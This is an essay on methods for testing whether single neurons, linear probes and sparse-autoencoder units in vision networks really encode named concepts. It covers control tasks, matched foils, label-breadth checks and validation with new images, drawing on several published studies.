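A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between tasks was 26 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. Hewitt and Liang call this gap "selectivity", which is different from the selectivity of a neuron.

The gap can also reveal an effect of training that a random-weight control misses. On the real task, a linear probe scored almost the same with an untrained network (96.3%) as with the second layer of the trained one (96.6%). But the gap was 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained one, so the probe relied less on memorising words with the trained network.

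In NeuronClassifier, the search for a neuron is the only step that can act like memorising. Choosing one neuron out of 3,840 takes slightly less than 12 bits, but that is enough to produce the 53% in the earlier illustration. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) similarly points out that the best possible solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters.

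A control task for neurons needs arbitrary categories that still apply to new photographs. The experimenter could group whole classes at random, for example calling hammers, tents and yarn "blickets", and search for the neuron that best identifies them. This control is most useful for testing broad concepts. Suppose a neuron ranks hammers above everything else but is unrelated to tents and yarn. It is correct on every trial with a hammer as the target and on a quarter of the rest, or 50% overall. A supposed "tool" neuron that scores 55% on hammers, axes and staplers may therefore detect only one of them. A single class such as rugs has no arbitrary grouping to compare with, so the shuffled labels have to serve as the control.

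The control score depends on the network as well as the method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when probes were applied to a random network instead of a trained one. Similarly, a network with many varied neurons is more likely to contain one that matches an arbitrary group of images. Real and arbitrary concepts should therefore be compared within the same network.

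### A minimal protocol

1. Before looking at any activations, fix the list of concepts and split the photographs of each class into a labelling set and a held-out set.
2. Choose a neuron for every concept using only the labelling set.
3. Calculate its AUC and exact four-way accuracy on the held-out set.
4. Calculate the same scores for the other neurons in its layer.
5. Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, at least 1,599 times for 80 concepts.
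6. Repeat the procedure with several random-weight networks and with the simple image features, allowing each its own search.
7. Correct for the number of concepts and report all of them, including failures.

The shuffles take little compute because they only reorder stored numbers. The random-weight networks are the only part of the protocol that requires running the photographs through a network again.

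| Result on held-out images | Reading |
|---|---|
| No better than shuffled labels after correction | No good evidence of a concept neuron; a high score on the labelling images was probably luck |
| Better than shuffled labels, but typical of the layer | The target photographs activate most neurons strongly |
| Unusual for the layer, but matched by random-weight networks | The neuron separates the photographs, but training may not be the reason |
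| Better than random-weight networks, but matched by a simple feature | The neuron may detect only colour, size or outline |
| Better than every control after correction | Training probably produced a neuron that picks out the concept in photographs of this kind |

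## Correct choices made for the wrong reason

A neuron can beat every control on held-out photographs and still not encode the named concept. Suppose a neuron responds to anything long and thin, and "pen" is the closest word the labelling method can find. Pens are long and thin in new photographs too, so testing on held-out images won't reveal the mistake. Comparing the neuron with simple image features might, but only if the experimenter measures the right feature.

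How well this neuron scores depends on how many foils are also long and thin. Assume that such objects always activate it more than anything else, but that it can't tell them apart. If k of the foils are long and thin, the pen wins one time in k + 1. If each foil has probability r of being long and thin, averaging over k gives an expected n-way accuracy of

[1 − (1 − r)^n] / (nr)

| Foils | r | Four-way accuracy | 32-way accuracy |
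|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with 10 long, thin classes among 200 | 4.5% | 93% | 53% |
| Random, with 34 long, thin classes among 200 | 17% | 78% | 19% |
| Only long, thin things, such as knives and hairbrushes | 100% | 25% | 3% |

The neuron looks like an excellent pen detector when the foils are random and only 10 classes contain long, thin objects, but its accuracy falls to chance when the foils are knives and hairbrushes.

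The second row is more troubling because a neuron that separates 34 classes from the other 166, and makes no finer distinction, scores 78% in four-way trials, the same as CVCL's published average. CVCL's neurons may well be more specific, but the average doesn't show that they are.

### Features that accompany the concept

A long, thin shape is a correlated feature because most pens have it, but so do many other things. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, looked for neurons that had been mistaken for object detectors because they responded to correlated features. They ran AlexNet on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs it classified correctly and recorded the activations of about 5,200 hidden neurons.

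One neuron met an earlier definition of a detector for Monarch butterflies but was a poor classifier of them. Monarchs appeared in 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most, and the definition required only 75%. Those 59 were about 5% of the 1,241 Monarch photographs in the full set, and another 72 didn't activate the neuron at all. When Gale and colleagues lowered the threshold to the level that best separated Monarchs from everything else, about 99% of the photographs above it showed something other than a Monarch.

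Much of that 99% is due to rarity, as with the rug detector's 2% precision, because only about one photograph in 580 showed a Monarch. In two-way image-choice trials with random foils, the same neuron would be correct at least 82% of the time. This is because the share of Monarchs above the best threshold was 82 percentage points higher than the share of other photographs above it, and a Monarch above the threshold always activates the neuron more strongly than a foil below it. Gale and colleagues conclude that such neurons respond to unknown features that are more common in one class than in others.

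They also examined three neurons with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus", each from a different network. For each neuron, buses made up less than 75% of the 60 photographs that activated it most. So a high score for overlap with buses didn't mean that buses activated the neuron most.

### Error margins

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, propose giving each neuron's label an error margin, the percentage of images without the concept that still activate the neuron. They studied the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and streets. They used a method based on formal logic to choose the labels from about two million Wikipedia categories, and collected the test images through Google image searches.

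*Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a neuron labelled "cross walk" responded to 91% of 47 held-out images of crossings and 29% of images found by searching for other labels. Some of these other images showed roads with cars or central reservations, and Dalal and colleagues suggest that those features may have triggered the neuron. Some may also have contained a crossing that the search term didn't mention.

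The article lists 37 neuron-label pairs where more than 80% of the target images activated the neuron. In 26 of them, more than half of the non-target images also activated it. These figures count any activation above zero, and a higher threshold lowers them. For the "central reservation" neuron, 85% of non-target images produced some activation, 20% activated it above 40% of its maximum, and 3% above 60%. The table gives the share of target images only for the lowest threshold, so it doesn't show how many central reservations higher thresholds would miss.

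For the label "buffet", 12.4% of non-target images exceeded 20% of the neuron's maximum activation. This error margin is a percentage of the images without buffets, so if buffets are rare, most detections can be wrong even with a margin this small. Dalal and colleagues misread it as meaning that at most about 12.4% of detections are wrong.

The margins also change with the photographs, so a margin measured on one collection is a poor guarantee for another. Dalal and colleagues repeated the measurement on 1,050 photographs from ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes, after paying people to add missing labels. Many margins were lower, but the share of non-target images that exceeded 40% of the crossing neuron's maximum rose from 1.5% to 9.8%, possibly because ADE20K has more street scenes. They counted the 20% threshold for "mountain and bushes" as confirmed by their statistical test, although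 its margin rose from 10.4% to 16.6%.

### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

The same article shows how several labels can pass for one neuron. Three methods each gave neuron 3 a different name, and Dalal and colleagues tested each name on held-out images:

| Label | Source of the label | Target images that activated the neuron | Other images that did | Mean activation for target images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
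| Night table | Formal logic | 100% | 56% | 2.52 |
| Dresser | CLIP-Dissect | 93% | 65% | 2.59 |
| Bedroom | GPT-4 | 98% | 63% | 4.70 |

In all three tests, the target images activated the neuron significantly more than the others. "Bedroom" seems the best description, since bedrooms produced by far the highest mean activation and the network was trained to recognise them. In a further test, 98% of images found by searching for "pillow" also activated the neuron. An experimenter who tested only "night table" would have seen a result of 100% and had little reason to test other concepts.

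A label can also be too broad, as when a neuron that responds only to flying birds is called a bird neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* introduces two checks for whether a measure can detect these errors. Both start with a neuron whose correct label is known:

- The missing-label check removes the concept's label from a random half of the images that have it. The label now covers only part of what activates the neuron, so it is too narrow.
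- The extra-label check adds the label to random other images until twice as many have it. The label is now too broad.

A useful measure should give the altered labels a lower score. The paper counts any drop of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a measure passes if its score drops for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the checks. The versions cover real neurons from vision and language models as well as simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly. For the real neurons, the average results include:

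| Measure | Score dropped with missing labels | Score dropped with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the neuron's top images that show the concept | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Share of the concept's images that activate the neuron | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC as used for image-choice trials | 52.8% | 99.99% |
| WPMI, the basis of CLIP-Dissect's scoring | 95.9% | 58.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
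| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The first measure ignores everything outside the neuron's top images, so labelling more images can never lower it. Any check that only shows people the top images has the same weakness. The second measure stays about the same when labels are removed at random, because the images that are still labelled activate the neuron just as often as before. Accuracy changes little when a concept is rare, because most images neither show it nor activate the neuron. The results for WPMI depended on its settings, and the paper treats them as inconclusive.

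The AUC used for image-choice trials fails only the missing-label check. It therefore detects labels that are too broad but often misses ones that are too narrow, such as "rocking chair" for a neuron that responds just as strongly to folding chairs.

The formula from the pen example extends this result to trials with more images. Suppose a neuron labeled "rug" responds equally to every rug and every doormat, and to nothing else, and that rugs and doormats are two of 200 equally common classes. Each foil has a 1 in 199 chance of being a doormat. When one doormat appears, the neuron still picks the rug half the time, so it is right in 99.2% of four-way trials.

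Suppose the neuron responds only to rugs, but the label is "floor covering" and the targets are half rugs and half doormats. When the target is a rug, it is always chosen. When the target is a doormat, it ties with the foils at zero and is chosen by chance in one trial in n, where n is the number of images per trial. The expected accuracy is 1/2 + 1/(2n), which is 62.5% with four images and doesn't depend on how rare the concept is.

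| Label for an otherwise perfect neuron | AUC | Four-way accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Covers half of what the neuron responds to | 0.997 | 99.2% | 0.71 |
| Covers twice as much as the neuron responds to | 0.75 | 62.5% | 0.70 |

The correlation drops about equally in both cases, but the image-choice score differs greatly between them. If a neuron's label is half as broad as it should be, its score falls by less than one percentage point, which is too little to notice in five trials or even several hundred. Using 32 images per trial would lower its score to 93%, because a doormat would more likely be among the foils.

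This weakness also appears with real subcategories, not only when labels are removed at random. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* repeated the missing-label check with subcategories from a hierarchy of English words, on 400 neurons built to represent broader ImageNet categories. The AUC dropped for 54% of the neurons, compared with 52% when labels were removed at random.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

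A neuron may respond to rugs, waffles and zebras without representing anything they have in common. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* treats "rug" as another label that is too narrow, because it names only one of the things that activate the neuron. If all three activate the neuron equally and nothing else in the 200 classes does, then by the same arithmetic the neuron used as a classifier is right in 98.5% of four-way trials with rugs, and it would do equally well with waffles or zebras.

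It can be hard to tell whether a neuron has several meanings or one vague meaning. Neuron 54 in Dalal and colleagues' network responded to 99% of images of skyscrapers and 91% of images of hedges, which seem unrelated. But it also responded to about 70% of the other images, so it may be responding to something common in outdoor scenes.

The choice of images can completely hide a neuron's other meanings. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes this problem in BERT, a language model. Individual neurons seemed to encode a single, simple concept, but repeating the experiment on the same model with a different dataset gave different results. The paper therefore distinguishes concepts that hold within one dataset from concepts that hold globally. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* suggests that looking only at the text that activated each neuron most also contributed to the problem.

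If a collection of images has no waffles, testing on it can't reveal that a vision network's "rug" neuron also responds to waffles. A better statistic can't solve this problem. Correlation, for example, passes both label checks, but it is still calculated only from the images in the collection.

Gale and colleagues found a related disagreement when they generated images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible and asked people whether the images had an object in common. At least 80% of viewers said yes for under 5% of the neurons tested in two hidden layers. Even for these neurons, the object people named matched the class of the most activating real photograph only 34% of the time in one layer and 23% in the other. In the output layer, where each neuron has a known class, the match rate was 95%.

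### Building matched foils

Matched foils share a suspected feature with the target but don't show the concept. An experimenter can build them from the stored activations and a few extra photographs:

1. Using the labelling images, calculate the AUC for pens against each other class separately. Classes with an AUC near or below 0.5 are the ones the neuron confuses with pens or prefers to them.
2. Look for what those classes share with pens, such as shape, colour, texture or use. Add classes that share the feature but are missing from the collection.
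3. For each held-out pen, choose foils from these classes with a similar size, colour and ratio of length to width.
4. Run the trials twice with the same pens, once with random foils and once with matched foils.

The first step should use only labelling images, for the same reason that choosing the neuron should. If the foils are the individual photographs that happened to rank above the pens, selection alone will lower the score.

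The experimenter should also test pens that don't look long and thin, such as a pen photographed end-on. If the neuron responds to long, thin shapes, those pens should activate it much less than a knife does. If it responds to pens, they should still activate it more than the knife does.

All three foils need to match the target's shape. If 10 of the 200 classes are long and thin, the shape neuron's four-way accuracy would be 93% with three random foils and about 49% with one matched foil and two random ones. Because 49% is still well above the 25% expected by chance, an experimenter could mistake it for partial knowledge of pens.

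| Four-way accuracy with matched foils, after a high score with random ones | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Almost as high | The neuron distinguishes pens from things that share the feature |
| Clearly lower but above 25% | It responds partly to the shared feature and partly to something more specific to pens |
| About 25% | It responds only to what the pens and foils share |
| Well below 25% | It prefers something among the foils; it may be a knife neuron that responds weakly to pens |

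Some loss of accuracy is normal, because even a neuron that encodes pens will reject knives less reliably than umbrellas. To see how much of the loss comes from the photographs, the experimenter can run the same trials with a stronger network, such as one trained on ImageNet. If the accuracy of that network's pen neuron falls from 95% to 85% while the tested neuron's falls from 93% to 30%, the photographs alone probably don't explain the tested neuron's loss.

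The test needs enough pens to distinguish a real result from chance. With eight held-out pens and 40 matched foils, the AUC of a neuron that can't separate them has a standard deviation of 0.11. An AUC of 0.70 would then be weak evidence that the neuron recognises pens. With 50 pens and 250 foils, the standard deviation drops to about 0.045, and 0.70 would be strong evidence.

### Why white backgrounds make the test easier

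Ke and colleagues' photographs of single objects on white backgrounds leave out most of the clutter that could obscure a neuron's response to the target. Averaging the activation map dilutes the response to a small object, so in an ordinary photograph, a faint response to patterned curtains that fill the picture could raise the average more than a strong response to a small pen on a desk. A white background avoids this problem if white doesn't activate the neuron.

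White backgrounds also remove context cues, which makes a success more informative in one respect. In ordinary photographs, a neuron that responds to desks could pass as a pen neuron because pens often lie on desks. This couldn't happen if every object appeared alone. A night table on a white background would also be a good test of whether Dalal and colleagues' neuron 3 responds to the table or to the bedroom around it. But a plain background doesn't remove cues from the object itself, and may make its outline easier to detect.

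The experimenter can separate the object from its surroundings by cutting the objects out of their white backgrounds and pasting them into scenes. Within each trial, the target and foils should appear in the same scene and cover about the same share of it, so that differences in background don't affect the result. A neuron that picks pens on white but fails in a shared cluttered scene may still detect pens, because averaging the activation map can hide its response. Taking the map's maximum instead could recover it. The experimenter should also compare an empty desk with a pen on grass. If the empty desk produces the higher activation, the neuron responds more to the pen's usual surroundings than to the pen.

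## Concepts the network holds that no single neuron shows

CVCL had no neuron for 33 of the 64 classes in its original Konkle test, but a linear probe fitted to the same encoder averaged 90.7% over all 64. If every class counted equally, the probe must have averaged at least about 82% on those 33 classes, even if it was perfect on the other 31 ((64 × 90.7 − 31 × 100) / 33 ≈ 82). The encoder's output evidently contained the information needed to identify most of these classes, but the search for single neurons missed it.

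A search can miss a concept in several ways, and most of them are cheap to check.

### No neuron gets the word

If "trivet" isn't in the concept set, a network with an excellent trivet detector will appear to have none. Ke and colleagues avoided this by including all 200 class names. Testing another concept later requires adding the word and repeating the labelling, but not running the network again. The new word may replace a neuron's existing label, so the old results can change too.

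Even a word on the list can be passed over for a near-synonym, as "rug" was for "carpet" in the earlier example. One remedy is to accept several names for each class, such as "boot" and "sneaker" for shoes. The experimenter should write the lists of accepted names before seeing any labels and use the same lists for the random-weight network, because longer lists increase coverage by chance.

Searching for the neuron with the highest AUC on labelled photographs avoids both problems, since no words compete for the neuron.

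### Low activations and small objects

A neuron can also signal a concept by responding less. Suppose every photograph of a rug activates a neuron more weakly than 92% of other photographs do. The neuron's AUC for rugs is then 0.08, and picking the highest activation in a four-way trial finds the rug only 0.05% of the time (0.08³). Picking the lowest activation would find it 78% of the time (0.92³). NeuronClassifier can't find such a neuron, because CLIP-Dissect labels each neuron using the hundred images that activate it most.

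The remedy is to search for AUCs far from 0.5 in either direction. This doubles the number of chances to succeed by luck, so the shuffled labels and random-weight networks need the same two-way search. Low activations are also less informative in networks that replace negative values with zero, because many photographs can tie at zero. If all rugs give exactly zero but 30% of other photographs do too, picking the lowest activation from one rug and three other photographs, with ties broken at random, finds the rug only 63% of the time.

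Averaging a map of 7 × 7 cells, the usual size in the last block of a ResNeXt-50, can also hide a small object. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) measured how much averaging reduces accuracy in transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute separate numbers for each. The researchers fitted a linear separator for each concept to the activations of a Llama model that accepts images, then scored every patch. Their measure of accuracy was F1, which combines precision with the share of the concept's images found and has a maximum of 1.

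| Photographs | Average over all patches | Strongest patches only |
|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Pascal (objects and parts) | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| OpenSurfaces (materials) | 0.51 | 0.57 |

Most patches showing a concept scored no higher than the top patches of images without it, but most images with the concept had at least one patch that scored higher than those. These results come from fitted separators in a transformer, so they may not apply to single neurons in a convolutional network or to objects on white backgrounds.

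### A concept spread over two neurons

None of these remedies helps if no neuron encodes the concept by itself. Suppose two neurons, A and B, both respond mainly to how pale an object is, and a rug raises A's activation by 0.2 and lowers B's by the same amount.

| Photograph | Neuron A | Neuron B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark rug | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Grey rug | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Pale rug | 9.2 | 8.8 | 0.4 |
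| Hammer | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Umbrella | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Teapot | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 |

Neuron A has an AUC of 0.56 for rugs and neuron B has 0.44, so each alone is nearly useless as a rug classifier. In four-way trials against the hammer, umbrella and teapot, each neuron is right only when the target is the pale rug. The difference A − B cancels the effect of paleness, ranks every rug above every other object, and gives the right answer in every trial. A linear probe could find this difference by giving A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −1.

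A network may spread a concept over several neurons, which is called distributed coding, because it has too few neurons to give each concept its own. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, or weighted combination of neurons. These directions can't all be at right angles, so the features interfere slightly with one another. The interference does little harm if only a few features are present in any one image. In superposition, each neuron contributes to many features, which is one explanation for why some neurons respond to unrelated things. A network with plenty of neurons could still spread a concept over several of them, so distributed coding alone doesn't prove superposition.

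### Single filters and learned combinations

*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) was an early large comparison of single neurons with combinations of neurons. Fong and Vedaldi used the Broden images and mainly studied AlexNet, whose channels they call filters. For each of 1,189 concepts, they fitted a linear probe to the averaged activation maps of all the filters in a layer, then tested it on new images, half of which contained the concept. To test a single filter, they took the one with the largest weight in the probe and fitted a new weight and threshold to it alone. They also compared single filters with combinations at marking the pixels that belonged to a concept, using the 682 concepts with outlines. For this task, they chose the single filter that best overlapped with the concept's pixels.

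| Share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the single filter | First layer | Third layer | Fifth layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the image contains the concept | 87.8% | 85.0% | 88.1% |
| Marking the concept's pixels | 91.6% | 84.0% | 75.7% |

The first comparison may be slightly unfair to single filters, because the filter with the largest weight in a combination isn't necessarily the best one alone. The second comparison doesn't have this problem, and the combination still usually performed better.

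Accuracy in deciding whether an image contained a concept stopped improving at about 15 filters for scenes and by 50 for most other kinds of concept. Individual filters also helped to identify several concepts. For example, one in the fifth layer seemed to respond to the torsos of farm animals and helped to identify sheep, horses and cows.

Fong and Vedaldi also found that combining filters raised the score to five to six times the single-filter score in self-supervised networks, which learn without human labels, but only two to four times in supervised ones. These ratios presumably refer to marking the pixels that show a concept, since accuracy on balanced images is already 50% by chance and can't increase sixfold.

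CVCL's vision encoder also learned without labels, whereas the ResNeXt-50 that outperformed it learned from labelled ImageNet classes. Part of the difference in coverage and accuracy may therefore come from how the networks distribute concepts across neurons, rather than how many concepts they encode. Comparing single neurons can't separate these explanations.

### Probes with a limited number of neurons

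An experimenter can see how widely a concept is spread across neurons by limiting a probe to one neuron, then two, five, fifty. If one neuron does almost as well as the full set, it was probably missed in the original search. If accuracy keeps rising as neurons are added, the information is spread across many of them.

In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested sparse probes on ResNet-18 networks trained on a tenth of ImageNet. The probes had to detect two concepts: "snake", which covers 17 classes, and a transition from fine to coarse detail. They trained each probe normally for half its training time, set all but the k largest weights to zero, then continued training the remaining weights. The sparse probes learned both concepts to some extent but did much worse than probes that kept all their weights. The snake result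 is more reliable because its test set had 170 images, while the other had 20.

Konz and colleagues also estimated which training images most influenced the probes. For the snake probes limited to a few neurons, most of these images had a honeycomb texture resembling scales. This suggests that those few neurons mainly detected scaly textures, and that recognising a snake required more neurons.

Combining even a few neurons gives many more ways to match a concept by chance than using a single neuron does. Specifying one neuron out of 3,840 takes about 12 bits, while specifying five takes about 53, not counting their weights. The control runs should therefore use the same number of neurons as the real probe.

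### What a probe adds and what it risks

A linear probe with 2,048 weights and a threshold can reproduce any yes-or-no labelling of up to 2,049 images, unless their activations line up in some special way. The last block of CVCL's encoder has 2,048 neurons, and half of the Konkle collection is 1,703 photographs. A probe could therefore separate the rugs from the other photographs in that half perfectly even if the activations were random numbers, so only its accuracy on held-out photographs counts as evidence.

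Testing a probe on held-out photographs rules out pure memorising, but it doesn't answer the earlier objection that the probe built the distinction itself. Control tasks and random-weight networks help to assess that objection. It is also useful to test the probe on a different collection of photographs. Konz and colleagues first fitted probes to concepts from Broden but abandoned them because they didn't generalise well to ordinary ImageNet photographs.

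A single neuron can't learn the task, so its success is stronger evidence than a probe's, but its failure says very little. Even CLIP lost almost 8 points when one neuron replaced text matching. The two methods are most informative together:

| Neuron | Probe | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | The layer holds the information in linear form, and one neuron carries some of it. If the scores are close, it carries nearly all that a linear readout can find. |
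| Fails | Passes | The information is probably spread over many neurons, or the search overlooked a good one. The probe may also have built the distinction itself. |
| Passes | Fails | The probe probably had too few examples, or read a different layer. The neuron's success may also be luck. |
| Fails | Fails | There is no evidence of the concept in the layers tested. It may be in another layer, or in a form that a linear probe can't read. |

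Here "passes" means beating the controls on held-out photographs.

The third row can occur because a probe has to learn its weights from examples. It could copy the neuron by setting every other weight to zero, but with few examples it may not find those weights. Fong and Vedaldi examined 133 concepts for which a combination of fifth-layer filters did worse than a single filter, and 103 of them had at most 20 positive training images. The Konkle collection has about 17 photographs per class, so a failed probe there is also weak evidence that the network doesn't encode the concept.

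*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) gives a clear example of the second row. It examines a network that reconstructs the paths of neutrinos. A linear probe using all 256 numbers in the network's representation predicted the error in the reconstructed direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single unit of a sparse autoencoder passed the paper's validation tests for this. The autoencoder's units are not the network's own neurons, and are supposed to make such information easier to find in one place.

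### Using sparse autoencoder units as neurons

A sparse autoencoder converts a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers from which it can approximately reconstruct them:

z = σ(W₁(e − b) + c), and e ≈ W₂z + b

Here e is the list of neuron activations, z is the list of unit activations, and W₁, W₂, b and c are learned in training. The function σ sets most of z to zero. In one common design, it keeps only the K largest values for each image. According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), the number of units ranges from twice to more than 100 times the number of neuron activations.

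Each unit in the autoencoder computes a weighted sum of neuron activations, so a single unit could learn the difference A − B from the toy example and detect rugs. The autoencoder learns these weights from unlabelled images, so a unit that detects rugs is less open than a probe to the objection that it learned the task from labelled examples. However, the weights still come from extra training outside the original network.

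The image-choice test works as before, with a unit in place of the neuron. *SPARC* (2025) uses a yes-or-no test instead. For each unit's activation z, it fits a weight w and a threshold term b so that σ(wz + b) gives the probability that the concept is present. Here σ is now the logistic function. For each of 432 labels from the Open Images collection, it keeps the unit with the lowest prediction error. Because w can be negative, this method also finds units whose activation is lower when the concept is present.

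Autoencoders make two of the earlier problems worse. Most units are at zero for most images, so ties are common and need a fair rule. Autoencoders also have far more candidate units, so the best score expected by luck is higher. With 17 target photographs, the best of 100,000 independent, meaningless units would have an AUC of about 0.81, compared with 0.75 for the best of 3,840 neurons.

The results so far are mixed. Goldberg and colleagues looked for the best unit for each concept in an autoencoder trained on CLIP. These units reached F1 scores of 0.58 on COCO, 0.48 on OpenSurfaces and 0.67 on Pascal. Using only the strongest patches made no difference here, so averaging isn't always harmful. The scores are lower than those of the fitted separators in the earlier table, but the separators came from a different network, so the gap doesn't show how much using a single unit lowers the score.

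In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of autoencoder on the outputs of CLIP and of DINOv2, a network trained without captions. They matched the autoencoders' units to human annotations, including 312 attributes of birds such as bill shape and throat colour. With CLIP, even sets of up to three units scored well below linear probes fitted to the same outputs. Klotz and colleagues conclude that individual units recover only part of the attribute information. Scores were higher for the 80 kinds of object in COCO, which are easier to tell apart than shades of plumage.

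Failing to find a unit for a concept is also weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. Klotz and colleagues found no good match for purple underparts, probably because very few of the birds had them. Units can also differ between training runs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) presents ConSDL, an alternative to sparse autoencoders meant to find more consistent units across runs. With only the best one or five units as classifiers, ConSDL scored close to the strongest autoencoders on six image collections, so the added consistency seems to lower scores only slightly.

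Researchers also haven't settled whether autoencoder units are easier to interpret than neurons. Chiaburu and colleagues cite studies on both sides. In their own experiments on vision networks, the usual measures of interpretability didn't correlate with one another or with a test of how well a written explanation predicts a unit's activations.

### Units with gaps

Sparse autoencoders can introduce feature absorption, in which a general unit stops responding to some examples because a more specific unit responds instead. Suppose one unit responds to rugs and another to Persian rugs. Training rewards keeping few units active, so for photographs of Persian rugs, the Persian rug unit may also represent the general rug concept, leaving the rug unit at zero.

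If 40% of the test rugs are Persian and the rug unit performs at chance on those but perfectly on the rest, its four-way accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70%. A mediocre unit that misses rugs at random could get the same score. A tester can distinguish the two by checking whether the missed rugs are of one kind, then searching for a unit that responds to them. The rug unit's top images won't reveal the gap, because they will all show rugs.

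Feature splitting is a related fault in which several specific units each respond to part of a concept and no general unit responds to all of it. For both faults, Klotz and colleagues use a small set of units and count the concept as present if any of them is active. They first choose the unit that best matches the annotations, remove the images it covers, and choose the next unit to match the remaining images. They stop when adding another unit no longer improves the F1 score.

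This step-by-step search beat the best single unit for every kind of autoencoder tested. Taking the units with the highest individual scores works badly, because they tend to cover the same images and add their own false alarms. With ten units per concept, one autoencoder scored 0.16 on COCO using the highest-scoring units and 0.40 using the search, after subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 units for each bird attribute, half of the attributes needed no more than five.

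Counting a concept as present when any of several units is active can catch examples that a single unit misses, but it can't remove a unit's false alarms. For example, the units matched to "orange upperparts" also responded to birds with orange underparts. Adding a unit for upperparts would only produce more false alarms, because the rule would then flag every bird with visible upperparts. A linear probe can require both the orange and upperparts signals by giving each a positive weight and setting a high threshold, which may explain part of its advantage on the bird attributes.

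## Confirming the label with new images and by switching the neuron off

If "rug" is the right label for a neuron, photographs of rugs from any source should activate it, including photographs that weren't used to choose the label. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) test this with images from the web in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*.

### New photographs

Dalal and colleagues choose labels with a logic-based method called Concept Induction. For each neuron, they take the photographs that produce at least 80% of its highest activation and those that produce at most 20%. Each photograph comes with a list of the objects in it. A reasoning program then finds the category, or pair of categories, that best separates the two groups. The crossing neuron discussed earlier got its label, "cross walk", this way.

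A Google Images search for the label "cross walk" returned 233 images. The first check used 186 of these (80%), and the rest were set aside. The neuron activated for 165 of the 186 (88.7%). A label is confirmed if at least 80% of its images activate the neuron, so "cross walk" passed.

By design, the rule does not account for how often the neuron activates for anything else, so a neuron that responds to 90% of all photographs would pass with almost any label. As a second check, a Mann–Whitney test compares the neuron's activations on the images set aside with its activations on images found using other labels. This amounts to testing whether the neuron's AUC differs from 0.5.

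Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with SUN2012, another collection of scene photographs. They trained several networks but analysed only the most accurate one, an InceptionV3. Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, later retrained that architecture on SUN2012 and ran the procedure again.

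| Network (64 neurons each) | Source of the labels | Confirmed by the 80% rule | Also passed the rank test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2, ADE20K scenes | Concept Induction | 20 | 19 |
| ResNet50V2, ADE20K scenes | CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet50V2, ADE20K scenes | GPT-4 | 27 | 25 |
| InceptionV3, SUN2012 scenes | Concept Induction | 32 | 29 |
| InceptionV3, retrained | Concept Induction | 25 | 24 |

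The method transfers to a second network, but retraining cut the number of confirmed neurons from 32 to 25, a larger change than the "slight differences" the second paper describes. The low count for CLIP-Dissect is a reason for caution about NeuronClassifier, which uses CLIP-Dissect's labels. It isn't a direct measure of NeuronClassifier's labels, though, because NeuronClassifier chooses the best of thousands of neurons for each concept, while this test kept the label of every neuron in a small layer.

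Many of the 32 confirmed neurons in the first SUN2012 network were not very selective. On average, 53% of the images for other labels activated them. The "fence" neuron activated for 99% of fence images and 78% of the others. The published medians suggest that any value above zero counted as activating a neuron.

The rank test is stricter but still fairly easy to pass. The published percentages are consistent with 20 target images and 1,260 others for each neuron. With those sample sizes, the AUC of a neuron that ranked images at random would have a standard deviation of 0.065, so an AUC of about 0.63 is enough to pass. The published z-scores convert to a median AUC of about 0.80 for the 29 neurons that passed, ranging from 0.64 for "pole, handrail" to 0.94 for "crosswalk". After a Bonferroni correction for 32 tests, 26 would still pass.

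Some of these AUCs may be too low. The 1,260 other images seem to consist of 20 for each of the remaining 63 neurons, and six neurons had the label "snowy mountain". The test of each of those six therefore probably counted the photographs of snowy mountains for the other five as non-targets.

Web searches also return images of the wrong things. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, report that "edifice" brought up a model of wristwatch, and "base" anything from bed frames to military bases. They removed duplicates by hand, which left at least 140 images per keyword, but kept all the other results. It would be better to remove the wrong images before seeing any activations, because afterwards it is tempting to discard the images that the neuron missed.

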